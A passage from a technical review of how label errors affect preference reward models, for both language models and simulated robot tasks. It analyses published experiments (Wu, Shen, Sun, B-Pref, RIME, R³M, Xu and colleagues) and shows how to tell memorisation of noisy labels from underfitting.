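Wu doesn't specify which model supplied the margins for sorting the pairs, or whether a pair counted as hard when the model strongly preferred the response its label rejected. Accidentally swapping the two conditions would also produce this pattern, though nothing in the paper suggests that happened. Until someone repeats the experiment, the result is weak evidence that label errors on closely matched pairs are especially harmful.

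### Choosing the best of 64 responses

To test whether flipped labels matter when a reward model is used, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 HH-RLHF prompts with another language model, Gemma-3n-E4B. For each reward model, Wu then selected the highest-scoring response from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64. This method, called best-of-N selection, is a substitute for training a language model against the reward and takes less compute. Wu scored the selected responses with the reward model trained without added flips.

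Selecting responses with the reward model trained on unflipped labels raised the judged score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose, and at a 50% flip rate, selection was no better than random. Small losses in pairwise accuracy can therefore accompany a visible drop in the quality of selected responses, at least as scored by this judge.

But the judge is one of the reward models under test, so in the unflipped condition its own scores are used to evaluate its choices. It was also trained on HH-RLHF's original errors and would give another model higher scores for sharing them. The experiment therefore measures how far each model departs from the unflipped one, which may itself have underfitted or overfitted.

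Wu emphasizes that every reward model gave higher scores as the number of candidates grew, even the one trained with 50% of its labels flipped. This would happen with any scoring rule, including a random one, because the highest of 64 scores tends to exceed the highest of two. Rising scores therefore don't show whether the reward model has learned the errors.

### When 79% of peak accuracy may be a coin toss

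Shen and colleagues had earlier concluded that flipped labels barely affect reward models until 30–40% of the labels are wrong. They trained four models on four preference datasets of about 30,000 to 200,000 pairs and reported how much of its peak accuracy each model kept when 30% of labels were flipped.

| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
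| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Reporting accuracy as a percentage of its peak makes losses look small, because guessing already scores 50%. A model that peaks at 65% accuracy would still score 77% of its peak by guessing. If Llama 2 peaked at 65% on HH-RLHF, the 78.9% in the table corresponds to an accuracy of 51.3%, and the model had learned almost nothing. The table of results doesn't include the peaks, so the next table covers several possible values.

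| Peak accuracy | Accuracy at 78.9% of peak | Share of peak kept by guessing | Share kept by copying every flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 51.3% | 76.9% | 86.2% |
| 70% | 55.2% | 71.4% | 82.9% |
| 75% | 59.2% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| 80% | 63.1% | 62.5% | 77.5% |

If Llama 2's peak accuracy on HH-RLHF was below 77%, it lost more accuracy than a model would by reproducing every added flip on new pairs. DeBERTa reached only about 67% on the same dataset. If Llama 2's peak was close to that, memorising random flips alone can't explain the loss. It seems more likely that the training run failed to learn much at all, which would be extreme underfitting.

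A better measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that the model keeps, (A − 50)/(peak − 50), where A is the accuracy with flipped labels. With 30% of labels flipped, DeBERTa in Wu's experiment kept 93% of its peak accuracy but only 74% of its above-chance accuracy. The strongest results in Shen and colleagues' table also look less impressive by this measure, since a model that peaks at 75% and keeps 95% of that has lost 15% of its above-chance accuracy.

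The results for UltraFeedback and LMSYS still show robustness to the flipped labels. If those models' accuracy peaked at 70%, it would have fallen to 83% of that peak had they learned to reproduce every flip, but they kept at least 92%. The high figures also suggest that the evaluation labels had no added flips, which the paper does not specify. Flipping 30% of the evaluation labels would have reduced the measured accuracy of even an unaffected model from 70% to 58%.

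Loss of information alone doesn't explain the differences between datasets. Shen and colleagues found that models needed at least half of SafeRLHF to reach 95% of their final accuracy, so losing usable information should hurt models more on SafeRLHF than on HH-RLHF. But flipping labels hurt three of the four models more on HH-RLHF. The exception, Llama 2 Chat, had already trained on part of HH-RLHF during RLHF, so it may have learned some of those preferences before it saw flipped labels.

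Memorisation over several epochs might account for the extra loss on HH-RLHF, but the paper gives neither the number of epochs nor the training accuracy. Its confidence results are evidence against memorisation. As more labels were flipped, the predicted probability that the preferred response would win moved towards 0.5. On UltraFeedback, the calibration error (the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) fell from 0.183 to 0.086 with 30% of labels flipped, because smaller margins corrected some of the models' overconfidence on RewardBench. If the models had confidently repeated the errors on new pairs, calibration would normally have worsened. Better calibration doesn't mean better judgement, however, since a model that gives every response the same score can have a calibration error of zero.

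### Errors that fall mostly on close pairs

Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments, varying the language model that produced the responses, the number of labels and the error rate. A trusted reward model supplied the true scores. A simulated annotator then labelled each pair correctly with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\beta\,|\Delta r|),$$

where Δr is the difference between the two true scores and β is the annotator's skill. Lowering β from 10 to 0.5 raised the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. The errors fell mostly on pairs with similar scores, as human mistakes probably do.

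A Bradley–Terry reward model can handle these errors more easily than random flips because the simulated annotator also follows a Bradley–Terry formula, with every true score multiplied by β. With enough data, ordinary training can fit the labels exactly and recover the correct order. Neither is guaranteed with random flips, as the earlier examples of three and four answers showed.

Sun and colleagues compared the Bradley–Terry model with a simpler classifier that ignores the pairing. The classifier is trained on individual responses labeled "won" or "lost", and its predicted log-odds of winning serve as the reward. Both methods trained only a small model on top of fixed numerical representations of the text. With 40,000 labels, Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifiers lost less performance as the error rate rose.

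The labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula at every error rate, so the wrong loss function can't explain why Bradley–Terry models fell behind. The cause must be how the methods learn from limited data. The Bradley–Terry network may have fitted individual errors, or it may have needed more labels to learn the same preferences. Training accuracy would help separate these explanations, but the comparison uses the true reward of the response each model picks from 500 candidates. This measure depends mainly on the few responses a model scores highest. A model could rank most pairs well and still do badly because it gives one poor response the highest score.

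The classifiers are part of a broader argument about what a reward model needs to get right. Sun and colleagues call a reward model order-consistent if it ranks every two responses as the true reward does:

$$\big(\hat r(y_1)-\hat r(y_2)\big)\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big) > 0.$$

Here r̂ is the learned score and r is the true one. A model that satisfies this condition picks the same best response as the true reward, even if its margins are wrong. The shrinkage Wu measured is therefore harmless for best-of-N selection as long as it preserves the order of the responses, but it can still matter in reinforcement learning.

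They also prove that a reward model that agrees closely enough with noisy labels must agree with the true order. The guarantee is too weak for the datasets discussed here. Even if a model matched 99% of its annotators' labels, the bound would guarantee a correct ranking on at most 60% of pairs, and real reward models match far fewer labels. If the flips are random and the error rate is known, converting noisy accuracy to clean accuracy gives a much more useful estimate.

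### Five passes and a test on random labels

A model has more opportunity to memorise labels when it sees them repeatedly. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for five epochs on HelpSteer2, a dataset with 8,677 training pairs. Its labels run from −3 to +3 and show how strongly the annotator preferred one response. The loss is a version of Bradley–Terry with learned boundaries between these seven levels.

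The researchers replaced 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training labels with levels drawn at random from a seven-level preference scale. Three of the levels favour the wrong response and one is a tie, so redrawing 75% of the labels reverses about 32% of the preferences. In that condition, reported accuracy on RewardBench was 72.2%, down from 84.3% without added errors. A model that reproduced the random labelling on new pairs would have scored about 59%.

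The researchers conclude that a model trained with 25% of labels redrawn performs as well as the original. Both models scored about 65% on RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models, but the noisy model scored 3.9 points lower on RewardBench. That difference may not mean much, because in separate runs where the researchers moved labels up or down by one level, RewardBench accuracy varied between 80.8% and 84.6% with no steady trend. All of these experiments used one random seed.

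Moving a label by one level never reverses a preference. At most, it turns a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference. The model's robustness when every label had moved by one level is therefore evidence about errors in preference strength, but not about reversed preferences.

Only this experiment includes training curves. When labels moved by one level, training accuracy fell as the share of moved labels rose, while validation accuracy hardly changed. The researchers take this as evidence that the model didn't memorise the noise, because memorising it would have led to high training accuracy and poor validation accuracy. With randomly redrawn labels, training and validation accuracy fell together, and they conclude that the model can't extract useful signal from purely random labels.

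Training accuracy would fall even if the model had memorised some of the labels, so it should be compared with the accuracy expected of a model that has memorised none. Without added errors, the model predicted the exact level for 29.7% of test pairs. With half the labels redrawn, a model that has memorised none should match about 30% of the intact labels and a seventh of the redrawn ones, or 22% overall. Exact accuracy well above 22% on the training set would be a sign of memorisation.

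The condition with 100% redrawn labels tests memorisation more cleanly because these labels contain no preferences. Apart from learning how often each level occurs, a model can only improve on them by memorising them. Training performance barely improved over the five epochs, so the model was poor at memorising labels unrelated to the text, at least with these settings.

Without added errors, the model predicted the exact level for 60.2% of training pairs, twice its rate on the test set, which is a clear sign of some memorisation. Perhaps it memorises a label more easily when the label agrees with a pattern it has already learned, as the reward models of Verhoeven and colleagues did with strong preferences.

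Afsharrad and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, which can hide overfitting late in training. The benchmark results are for that checkpoint, and a model from the end of the fifth epoch might have done worse.

### Correcting the errors to see what they did

Another way to find out whether label errors have harmed a reward model is to remove their influence and retrain it. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* proposes a method called SelectiveRM. A fixed language model first turns each prompt and response into a vector representing its meaning. The method then matches the labelled examples with the reward model's predictions, with a penalty that increases with the distance between their meanings and with the disagreement between label and prediction. It only has to match a chosen fraction of the data, so it leaves out the examples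 with the largest penalties, which tend to be those whose labels conflict with the model's predictions for similar responses.

Pan and colleagues, who developed the method, report that it outperforms earlier approaches on several benchmarks. If removing suspicious labels improves accuracy on clean held-out data, those labels were probably harming plain training. The plain model might have memorised individual errors, or the errors might have weakened the evidence for a subtle preference, so that the model never learned it. Removing wrong labels would help in both cases, so we can't tell from the improvement which one happened.

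Pan and colleagues' theoretical argument that plain training must memorise errors is also too strong. They split the expected loss on an example into a part from correct labels and a part from wrong ones, weighted by how often each occurs, and infer that minimising the total forces the model to fit the wrong labels. But when fewer than half the labels for an example are wrong, the correct part outweighs the wrong part, so minimising the expected loss still favours the true preference. Models memorise wrong labels when they fit a limited sample too closely, which the expected loss doesn't capture.

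The SelectiveRM paper also estimates how many labels are wrong in public datasets, using Cleanlab, a tool that flags suspicious examples. Cleanlab flagged 39.0% of HH-RLHF but only 6.1% of UltraFeedback. SelectiveRM is designed for ratings of individual responses, so these percentages don't estimate ε, the error rate for preference pairs. The 321,600 HH-RLHF examples are exactly twice the number of training pairs that Wu used, which suggests that each response was counted separately. A good response that lost to a better one would then have a negative label, and Cleanlab might flag it even though the annotator made no mistake.

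A developer could use a correction method for diagnosis by checking the plain model on the labels that the method left out. If the plain model matches 60% of these labels while a model trained on other data from the same source matches only 35%, the plain model has memorised some of them. If both models match 35%, it hasn't, and any gain from leaving those labels out must come from learning the remaining preferences better.

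## Reward models for games and robot control under label errors

In simulated games and robot tasks, researchers can flip a known share of labels and compare the reward model with the task's built-in score. Most published experiments instead report how well an agent performs after training on the learned reward. That performance also depends on how the agent explores and learns, so poor performance doesn't show whether the reward model underfit or overfit.

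### One label for many rewards

A judge gives one label for a pair of clips, but the reward model has to score every step. The margin is the difference between two sums,

$$m = \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t^A, a_t^A) - \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t^B, a_t^B),$$

where s<sub>t</sub> is the state at step t, a<sub>t</sub> is the action and H is the number of steps. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps, and Atari clips had 25 steps. The label doesn't show which steps made one clip better. Its gradient raises the reward of every step in the chosen clip and lowers the reward of every step in the other by the same amount, so a flipped label pushes all of them the wrong way.

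Summing rewards over many steps makes a wrong label easy to memorise. Suppose clip A beats clip B by a margin of 2, each clip has 50 steps, and the label wrongly favours B. Lowering the reward by 0.04 at each of A's steps and raising it by 0.04 at each of B's changes the margin to −2, which matches the wrong label. A change this small would barely affect the ranking of unrelated clips, but an agent that learns to stay near the states in clip B collects the extra 0.04 at every step, which adds up to 40 over 1,000 steps.

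A model can also rank every clip correctly while giving the wrong reward at each step. If a robot always lifts its leg just before it moves forward, rewarding the lift or the movement gives nearly the same total reward for a clip. This error isn't always harmful. In the 2017 robot experiments, agents trained with 1,400 error-free simulated labels did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, which gives the agent earlier guidance.

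### States that recur and states that don't

In a gridworld with 25 cells where the reward depends only on the agent's cell, the reward model can be a table of 25 numbers. With 1,000 comparisons between 10-step clips, each cell appears 800 times on average. Adding the same constant to every cell doesn't change any margin, so there are effectively 24 numbers to fit. The table could match any labels on 24 suitably varied comparisons, but it could not match hundreds of independently flipped labels. At ε = 0.2, a table with the right rewards would score close to 80% on both the training labels and noisy held-out labels.

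Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, prove a result for one-step problems with finitely many states and actions. For their robust training method, R³M, the average squared error in the margins is at most proportional to

$$\frac{4s + C\,|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{n},$$

where n is the number of labels, s is the number of corrupted ones, |𝒮||𝒜| is the number of state–action pairs and C is a constant. With a fixed number of states, the second term shrinks as labels accumulate. The first shrinks only if corrupted labels become a smaller share of the data. Random flips at a constant rate give s = εn, so the first term never falls below 4ε and the bound doesn't guarantee that the model recovers the true reward.

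A simulated robot's joint angles and speeds almost never repeat exactly, so the reward model has to treat similar states as having similar rewards. Correct labels can then offset wrong ones on similar movements. If nine labels favour faster running and one wrongly favours slower running, a model whose reward changes gradually between states will give faster running the higher reward. A more flexible model can also fit the wrong label, by giving a low reward to a joint angle that appears only in the faster clip of that pair.

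The true reward may change abruptly, for instance when a robot falls over. Bukharin and colleagues note that trying to fit these abrupt changes can make a model underfit everywhere else. Their method can treat labels from these regions as outliers, which improves the learned reward where the true reward is smooth but not where it changes abruptly. A label that such a method treats as an error may therefore reflect a real preference.

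A task with discrete actions doesn't necessarily behave like the gridworld. In the 2017 Atari experiments, the reward model took four 84 × 84 images as input, which gave it plenty of detail to tell clips apart. The researchers trained it for 200 epochs before the agent began learning, and used several kinds of regularisation to limit overfitting.

### Keeping validation loss near training loss

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* assumes that judges answer at random 10% of the time, so 5% of labels are wrong, but the researchers didn't measure this rate. They reasoned that people make some mistakes even when one clip is much better, so they kept the predicted probability of either choice between 0.05 and 0.95.

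The researchers trained several reward models, each on a sample drawn with replacement from the labels, and held out 1/e (37%) of the data for each. They adjusted a penalty on large weights to keep validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times training loss. The table shows the ratio four models would have if 5% of labels were flipped at random and every pair had a clear winner.

| Model | Training loss | Validation loss | Ratio |
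|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the preferences and memorised nothing | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Learned nothing | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| Memorised a third of the labels and learned nothing else | 0.48 | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| Full memoriser | 0.05 | 0.33 | 6.5 |

The ratio identifies the full memoriser, but it is the same for the best model and a useless one. The rule weakens the penalty in both cases. This could help the useless model, but it encourages the best one to memorise some labels. The third model is within the target range even though it can only guess on new pairs.

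The range also allows more memorisation when labels are worse. At a ratio of 1.5, the gap between the training and validation losses is a third of the validation loss, so the gap is 0.07 when validation loss is 0.22 and 0.22 when validation loss is 0.65. The ratio is useful for controlling regularisation, but a developer also needs the validation loss to detect underfitting. Clips that overlap across the training and validation sets can make the ratio misleadingly low.

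The paper reports agents' scores but not the reward models' accuracies. On most Atari games, human labels did as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. Randomly flipping roughly 10% of labels would remove a similar share of the information. But the 40% can't be converted into an error rate, because the researchers also mention inconsistency between contractors and uneven labelling speed as possible causes of the gap, and each human result comes from a single run.

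### What a 10% error rate did in B-Pref

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with simulated teachers that have access to the true reward but depart from it in specific ways. The "Mistake" teacher flips 10% of labels. Others mark close pairs as ties, skip clips that show too little of the desired behaviour, or give more weight to the end of a clip. The researchers tested two existing methods on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks.

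Both methods did fairly well with correct labels but often poorly with the Mistake teacher. They also struggled with a teacher whose choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, which makes errors most likely on close pairs. The stronger method, PEBBLE, first has the agent explore varied behaviour so that early comparisons are informative. Each of its reward networks had three layers of 256 units, which gives more than 100,000 weights, and the walking tasks used at most 2,000 labels. The networks had ample capacity to memorise the labels, but the results are agents' returns (total true reward) and success rates, which don't establish whether the networks did so.

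A rule for when to stop training can force a reward model to memorise wrong labels. Suppose a developer trains the model until it matches 97% of its labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the model must reproduce at least 70% of the errors to reach the target. If 30% are wrong, it must reproduce at least 90%. High training accuracy would then not show whether the model would memorise errors without the rule. The B-Pref paper doesn't specify a stopping rule for reward training, so anyone interpreting results from its code should check the code for one.

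Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing on the Walker task with the Mistake teacher, using 500 labels and five runs. They replaced label probabilities of 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05, and found only marginal gains. They describe this as following the 2017 work, but that work adjusted the model's predictions, not the labels. At a margin of −4, the gradient pushing the margin up has magnitude 0.93 under label smoothing and 0.24 under the 2017 adjustment, so the small gains from label smoothing aren't evidence that the 2017 adjustment would fail.

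### Higher error rates in RIME

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, tested error rates of up to 30%. Their learning curves are hard to compare across error rates because they used at least twice as many labels at rates of 20% and above. A separate experiment held the number of labels fixed and gave these average returns and success rates for their own method:

| Task | Labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 30% wrong, twice the labels |
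|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, return | 500 | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 |
| Quadruped, return | 2,000 | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 |
| Button Press, success | 10,000 | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% | 80.0% |
| Hammer, success | 20,000 | 46.5% | 41.2% | 1.8% | – |

Performance fell much more when the share of flipped labels rose from 20% to 30% than when it rose from 10% to 20%. By the earlier estimate for weak preferences, labels with 30% random flips carry only a quarter as much information as labels with 10%. This loss of information could explain much of the decline, and doubling the number of labels recovered a good part of the lost performance. But more labels would help whether the model was memorising errors or missing preferences, so the recovery doesn't show which problem it had.

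A comparison of training methods at a 30% error rate is more informative, because all the methods built on PEBBLE and differed mainly in how they handled suspicious labels.

| Training method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE with ordinary cross-entropy | 431 | 125 | 22.0% | 8.6% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 27.8% | 4.2% |
| Mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71.2% | 17.8% |
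| Dropping the labels with the highest loss | 572 | 295 | 74.1% | 37.6% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80.0% | 58.5% |

On Button Press, replacing cross-entropy with mean absolute error raised the success rate from 22% to 71%. The labels must therefore have carried enough information to learn the task, but training with cross-entropy failed to use it. Under mean absolute error, a label that strongly contradicts the model contributes almost no gradient, so the failure was plausibly caused by memorising wrong labels. Training accuracy could confirm this. The evidence for this is weaker on Walker, where the same change made little difference. Results also varied widely between runs on all four tasks.

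RIME also relies on suspicious labels having a high loss. If the model's loss on every correct label is at most ρ, it gives each correct choice a probability of at least e<sup>−ρ</sup>. For a wrong label on a pair the model fits equally well, the loss is then at least

$$-\log(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\log\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

At ρ = 0.5, this bound is 0.93. RIME sets aside labels whose loss exceeds a threshold based on the bound, plus an allowance for changes in the agent's behaviour. It reverses a label if the model gives it a probability below 0.1%. The filter has to work before the model memorises the errors, because a memorised wrong label has a low loss and passes the filter. To help the filter early in training, Cheng and colleagues first train the reward model to predict the exploration reward that the agent uses before any labels arrive.

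Five students with no robotics background also supplied 100 labels to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the labels disagreed with a reward function that experts had written, yet the robot trained with RIME learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed the one trained with PEBBLE. If the disagreements had been random flips, the 100 labels together would have carried about three bits of information, as much as three error-free answers, which is hardly enough to teach a backflip. The students were probably more reliable on pairs with an obvious winner, or the experts' function was a poor measure of what the students were judging.

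### Flipping the clearest pairs

Bukharin and colleagues tested their robust method on three simulated robots. R³M gives each label i its own correction δ<sub>i</sub>, so that the probability of the label becomes σ(m<sub>i</sub> + δ<sub>i</sub>), and adds a penalty of λ|δ<sub>i</sub>| to the loss. The best correction is

$$\delta_i = \max\left\{\log\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}-1\right) - m_i,\; 0\right\}.$$

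Substituting this into the loss shows that R³M caps the size of each label's gradient at λ. With λ = 0.2, a label at a margin of −4 has a gradient of magnitude 0.2 instead of 0.98. Every label with a margin below 1.39 gets a correction, including many correct labels on close pairs. A correction therefore doesn't prove that a label is wrong, though in the experiments labels with a correction were much more likely to be wrong than those without one.

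One test flipped the labels of the pairs with the largest differences in true reward. The mildest setting flipped 6.25% of labels. This implies training batches of 64 pairs, and rates of 12.5% and 25% in the other two settings. The table gives the agent's return as a share of its return when trained on the true reward, first for ordinary cross-entropy and then for R³M.

| Labels flipped | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
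|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.15 / 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

With 25% of labels flipped, both methods lost most of their return on HalfCheetah and Ant. To see why, suppose the differences in true reward follow a normal distribution, and the model starts from zero with a single feature that tracks the true reward. Each label changes the weight on this feature in proportion to the size of the difference. The largest quarter of the differences makes up about 52% of their total size, so flipping those labels slightly more than cancels the effect of the correct ones. Flipping 25% of labels at random would leave half of the weight change that fully correct labels produce.

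Wu found the opposite with language models, where flipping the easiest pairs left much of the signal intact. The robot results fit the arithmetic better, although Bukharin and colleagues didn't flip the same share of close pairs for comparison.

R³M usually did better than cross-entropy in this test and in two others, one where errors fell mostly on close pairs and one where judges gave more weight to the end of a clip. The differences were often small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers also chose the settings for both methods using the agent's true return, which a developer working with human labels couldn't measure.

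They attribute the harm from wrong labels to underfitting. Reducing the large losses on outliers makes the model fit the correct labels less well. Cheng and colleagues instead start from the observation that networks learn general patterns first and then overfit the noise. Both methods limit the influence of labels with a high loss, which would help in either case, so their success doesn't show which explanation is right.

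### When labels give a score for the whole trajectory

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) measured the reward model itself under label errors in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*. Their labels were returns for whole trajectories rather than preferences. They added errors by swapping labels between trajectories, varying the share swapped from zero to half.

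Swapping half of the returns does less damage than flipping half of the preferences. If a trajectory with true return g keeps its label with probability 1 − s and otherwise gets one from a random trajectory, its expected label is

$$(1-s)\,g + s\,\bar g,$$

where ḡ is the average return. At s = 0.5, differences between trajectories halve but their order stays the same. Preference labels flipped half the time carry no information at all.

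Early and colleagues used four navigation tasks in which the reward depends on earlier steps. In one, a treasure gives a reward only after the agent has collected a key, but the recorded state contains only the agent's position. They compared networks that remember earlier steps with a standard reward model, which scores each step separately and adds up the scores. The standard model predicted returns very poorly even with correct labels, because no reward based on position alone can fit these tasks.

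On nearly every measure, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before the best network with memory did as badly as the memoryless network did with no labels swapped. A large error can therefore come from a model that can't represent the preferences, in which case cleaning the labels wouldn't fix it. Errors in predicted returns generally grew more smoothly than errors in the rewards for individual steps. Checking only the returns could miss some of the damage to the step rewards that the agent trains on.

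### Measuring the reward model and measuring the agent

| Source | Label errors | Measures of the reward model | Measure of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* | Human mistakes, rate assumed | Validation loss, used to set regularisation | Return |
| Lee and colleagues | 10% random flips and other teachers | Visual comparison with the true reward, for perfect labels | Return or success rate |
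| Cheng and colleagues | Random flips up to 30% | None in the main comparisons | Return or success rate |
| Bukharin and colleagues | Three kinds of error | Share of wrong labels among those corrected | Return |
| Early and colleagues | Up to half of return labels swapped | Error in returns and step rewards | Return, without added errors |

None of these results includes both training and held-out accuracy at several error rates, which are needed to tell underfitting from overfitting. An agent's return is a poor substitute because it can fall sharply even when every label is correct. In a 2017 experiment with Pong, researchers trained the reward model only on simulated, error-free comparisons from the start of the agent's training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the true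 reward because its training data included no clips of more skilled play.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, measured accuracy with about 8% of choices wrong, using artificial items with known values. Their method treats quick answers as a sign of a strong preference. It matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model while using 61% to 83% of the data, and shuffling the response times confirmed that the gain came from the information in them. Because these tests all used about the same error rate, they don't show how accuracy changes as the error rate rises.

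Kaufmann and colleagues also propose a measure that is useful when rewards add up over time. It is the correlation between true and predicted distances:

$$\text{Corr}\big(|u(x)-u(x')|,\; |\hat u(x)-\hat u(x')|\big),$$

where u is the true value of an item and û is the learned one. Suppose a robot can stand still, shuffle or run, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 10 per step, and the model has learned 0, 9 and 10. It ranks all three pairs correctly, but the correlation between the distances is −0.32. An agent that can either shuffle constantly or run half the time and stand still for the rest would choose to shuffle, because the model predicts an average of 9 against 5. The true averages are 1 and 5. Held-out clips that each show a single behaviour would give this model 100% accuracy, while clips that mix running and standing would expose the mistake.

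## Systematic errors and changes in the data that mislead the diagnosis

The expected accuracies assume that labels flip at random, that every pair is equally likely to have a wrong label, that held-out pairs are independent of training pairs, and that the reward model will later score responses like those in its test set. Most experiments flip labels at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls reversing a fixed, randomly chosen share of pairs a standard protocol, and uses it to represent human labels that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". But subjective judgements are unlikely to be spread evenly across pairs, and when an assumption fails, training and held-out accuracy can still look normal.

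### When annotators share a rule

Suppose annotators always pick the longer of two answers, and the longer answer is worse in 20% of pairs. A reward model that scores answers by length matches all of its training labels and all of the held-out labels, so there is no gap between the two accuracies, but it matches only 80% of the true preferences. A model that fully memorised random label flips would have the same accuracy on training labels and true preferences, but it would score only 68% on noisy held-out labels.

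Neither annotator agreement nor planted flips can reveal a rule that annotators share, and a method that looks for labels that conflict with the model's predictions finds none.

A developer who picks the checkpoint with the highest held-out accuracy can end up with the worse model. If a random 10% of these labels also flip, the length-based model matches 90% of held-out labels, while a model that has learned the true preferences matches 74%.

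Annotators rarely share a rule so completely. Suppose the longer answer is better in 80% of pairs, 40% of annotators always pick the longer answer, the other 60% judge correctly, and each pair goes to one annotator at random. A model that fits the majority view ranks every pair correctly and matches 92% of labels. If the shares are swapped, so that 60% of annotators pick by length, a model that fits the majority view has a clean accuracy of only 80%. However, it still matches 92% of labels in training and on held-out pairs, and two randomly chosen annotators would still agree on 90.4% of pairs. Breaking accuracy down by annotator doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because in both the model matches every label from 60% of annotators and 80% of the labels from the rest. The breakdown reveals two groups but not which one is right.

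Some evidence suggests that a reward model scores higher when the test labels come from an AI judge that also labelled some of its training data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) compares its own reward model, trained on human judgements, with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, whose training data included comparisons judged by GPT-4. Skywork's model led by at most 2.2 points on three RewardBench subsets with human labels, but by 10.8 to 19.2 points on three with GPT-4 labels. The subsets are small, so these leads amount to about 3 of 280 pairs with human labels and 23 of 176 with GPT-4 labels. The subsets also contain different kinds of pairs, so Skywork's training on GPT-4's judgements may not explain the whole difference.

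Software bugs can also cause systematic label errors. Wu describes a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset that people found only by inspecting the data by hand, months after release. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. A held-out set drawn from the same files would have contained the same errors.

A reward model can't always distinguish systematic errors from random ones. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Stronger language models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may have favoured the response they read last. A reward model that scores each response separately isn't given their order, so if order did sway the annotators, it can't learn that bias as a rule. A model that takes both responses as input together can learn it, and Wang, Bukharin and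 colleagues trained theirs on both orders to reduce the effect.

Expert relabelling of a random sample is the most direct check. With 200 pairs, the standard error on a 20% error rate is 2.8 percentage points. The sample has to include labels that the model agrees with, because a model that has learned a mistaken rule from the annotators will agree with the wrong labels that rule produces. Experts are expensive and also make mistakes. If they err at random on 10% of pairs, they will dispute 26% of the labels in the first example instead of 20%. They will also miss errors from any rule they share with the annotators. Counting how often the longer answer wins requires no new labels and can suggest where to look, but longer answers may simply be better.

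### When the chance of an error depends on the pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, separate a person's real preference from the accident that corrupts its label. The person first chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and the label then flips as before, except that the flip probability depends on the pair x:

$$\varepsilon_x = \sigma(\omega \cdot h(x) + \omega_0).$$

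Here h is computed from three features of each response: its length, how predictable its text is under a language model, and its reward from the reward model. For each feature, h contains the average over the two responses and the absolute difference between them, so the flip probability doesn't depend on which response was labeled better. The weights ω are learned.

The labels alone can't separate people's preferences from label flips. If 30% of labels on a pair favour A, people may prefer A 30% of the time with no flips, or prefer it 90% of the time with a flip rate of 75%. The method resolves this by restricting the flip probability to a simple function of a few features, and by training the language model for a while before fitting the flip probabilities. The proof that the estimated flip model converges assumes that the estimated preferences are already accurate.

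Xu, Ye and colleagues used a flip model of this form and reversed every label whose flip probability exceeded 0.8, so the errors follow a rule that always treats the same content the same way. The researchers then trained language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and measured how well each model's implied rewards ranked clean test pairs. On the HH_Golden dataset, a 1-billion-parameter model reached 98.9% accuracy without added flips. The table compares this model's accuracy after flipping with that of a model that applies the errors to new pairs at the same rate.

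| Labels flipped | Expected if the model repeats the errors | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.1% | 93.5% |
| 20% | 79.3% | 83.5% |
| 30% | 69.6% | 73.3% |
| 40% | 59.8% | 58.6% |

Clean accuracy fell almost as far as it would if the models had learned the flips completely. Memorising individual labels could cause a similar drop, but each model trained for only one epoch, so a learned rule seems more likely. A held-out set with the same flips would probably have shown little of this drop.

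The flip-aware method kept accuracy at 98.8% with 40% of labels flipped. But the test favours the method, because the flips followed a logistic rule on known features and the method fitted a logistic rule on the length-based ones. In practice, a developer doesn't know which features mislead human annotators.

### Whether slight preferences contain more mistakes

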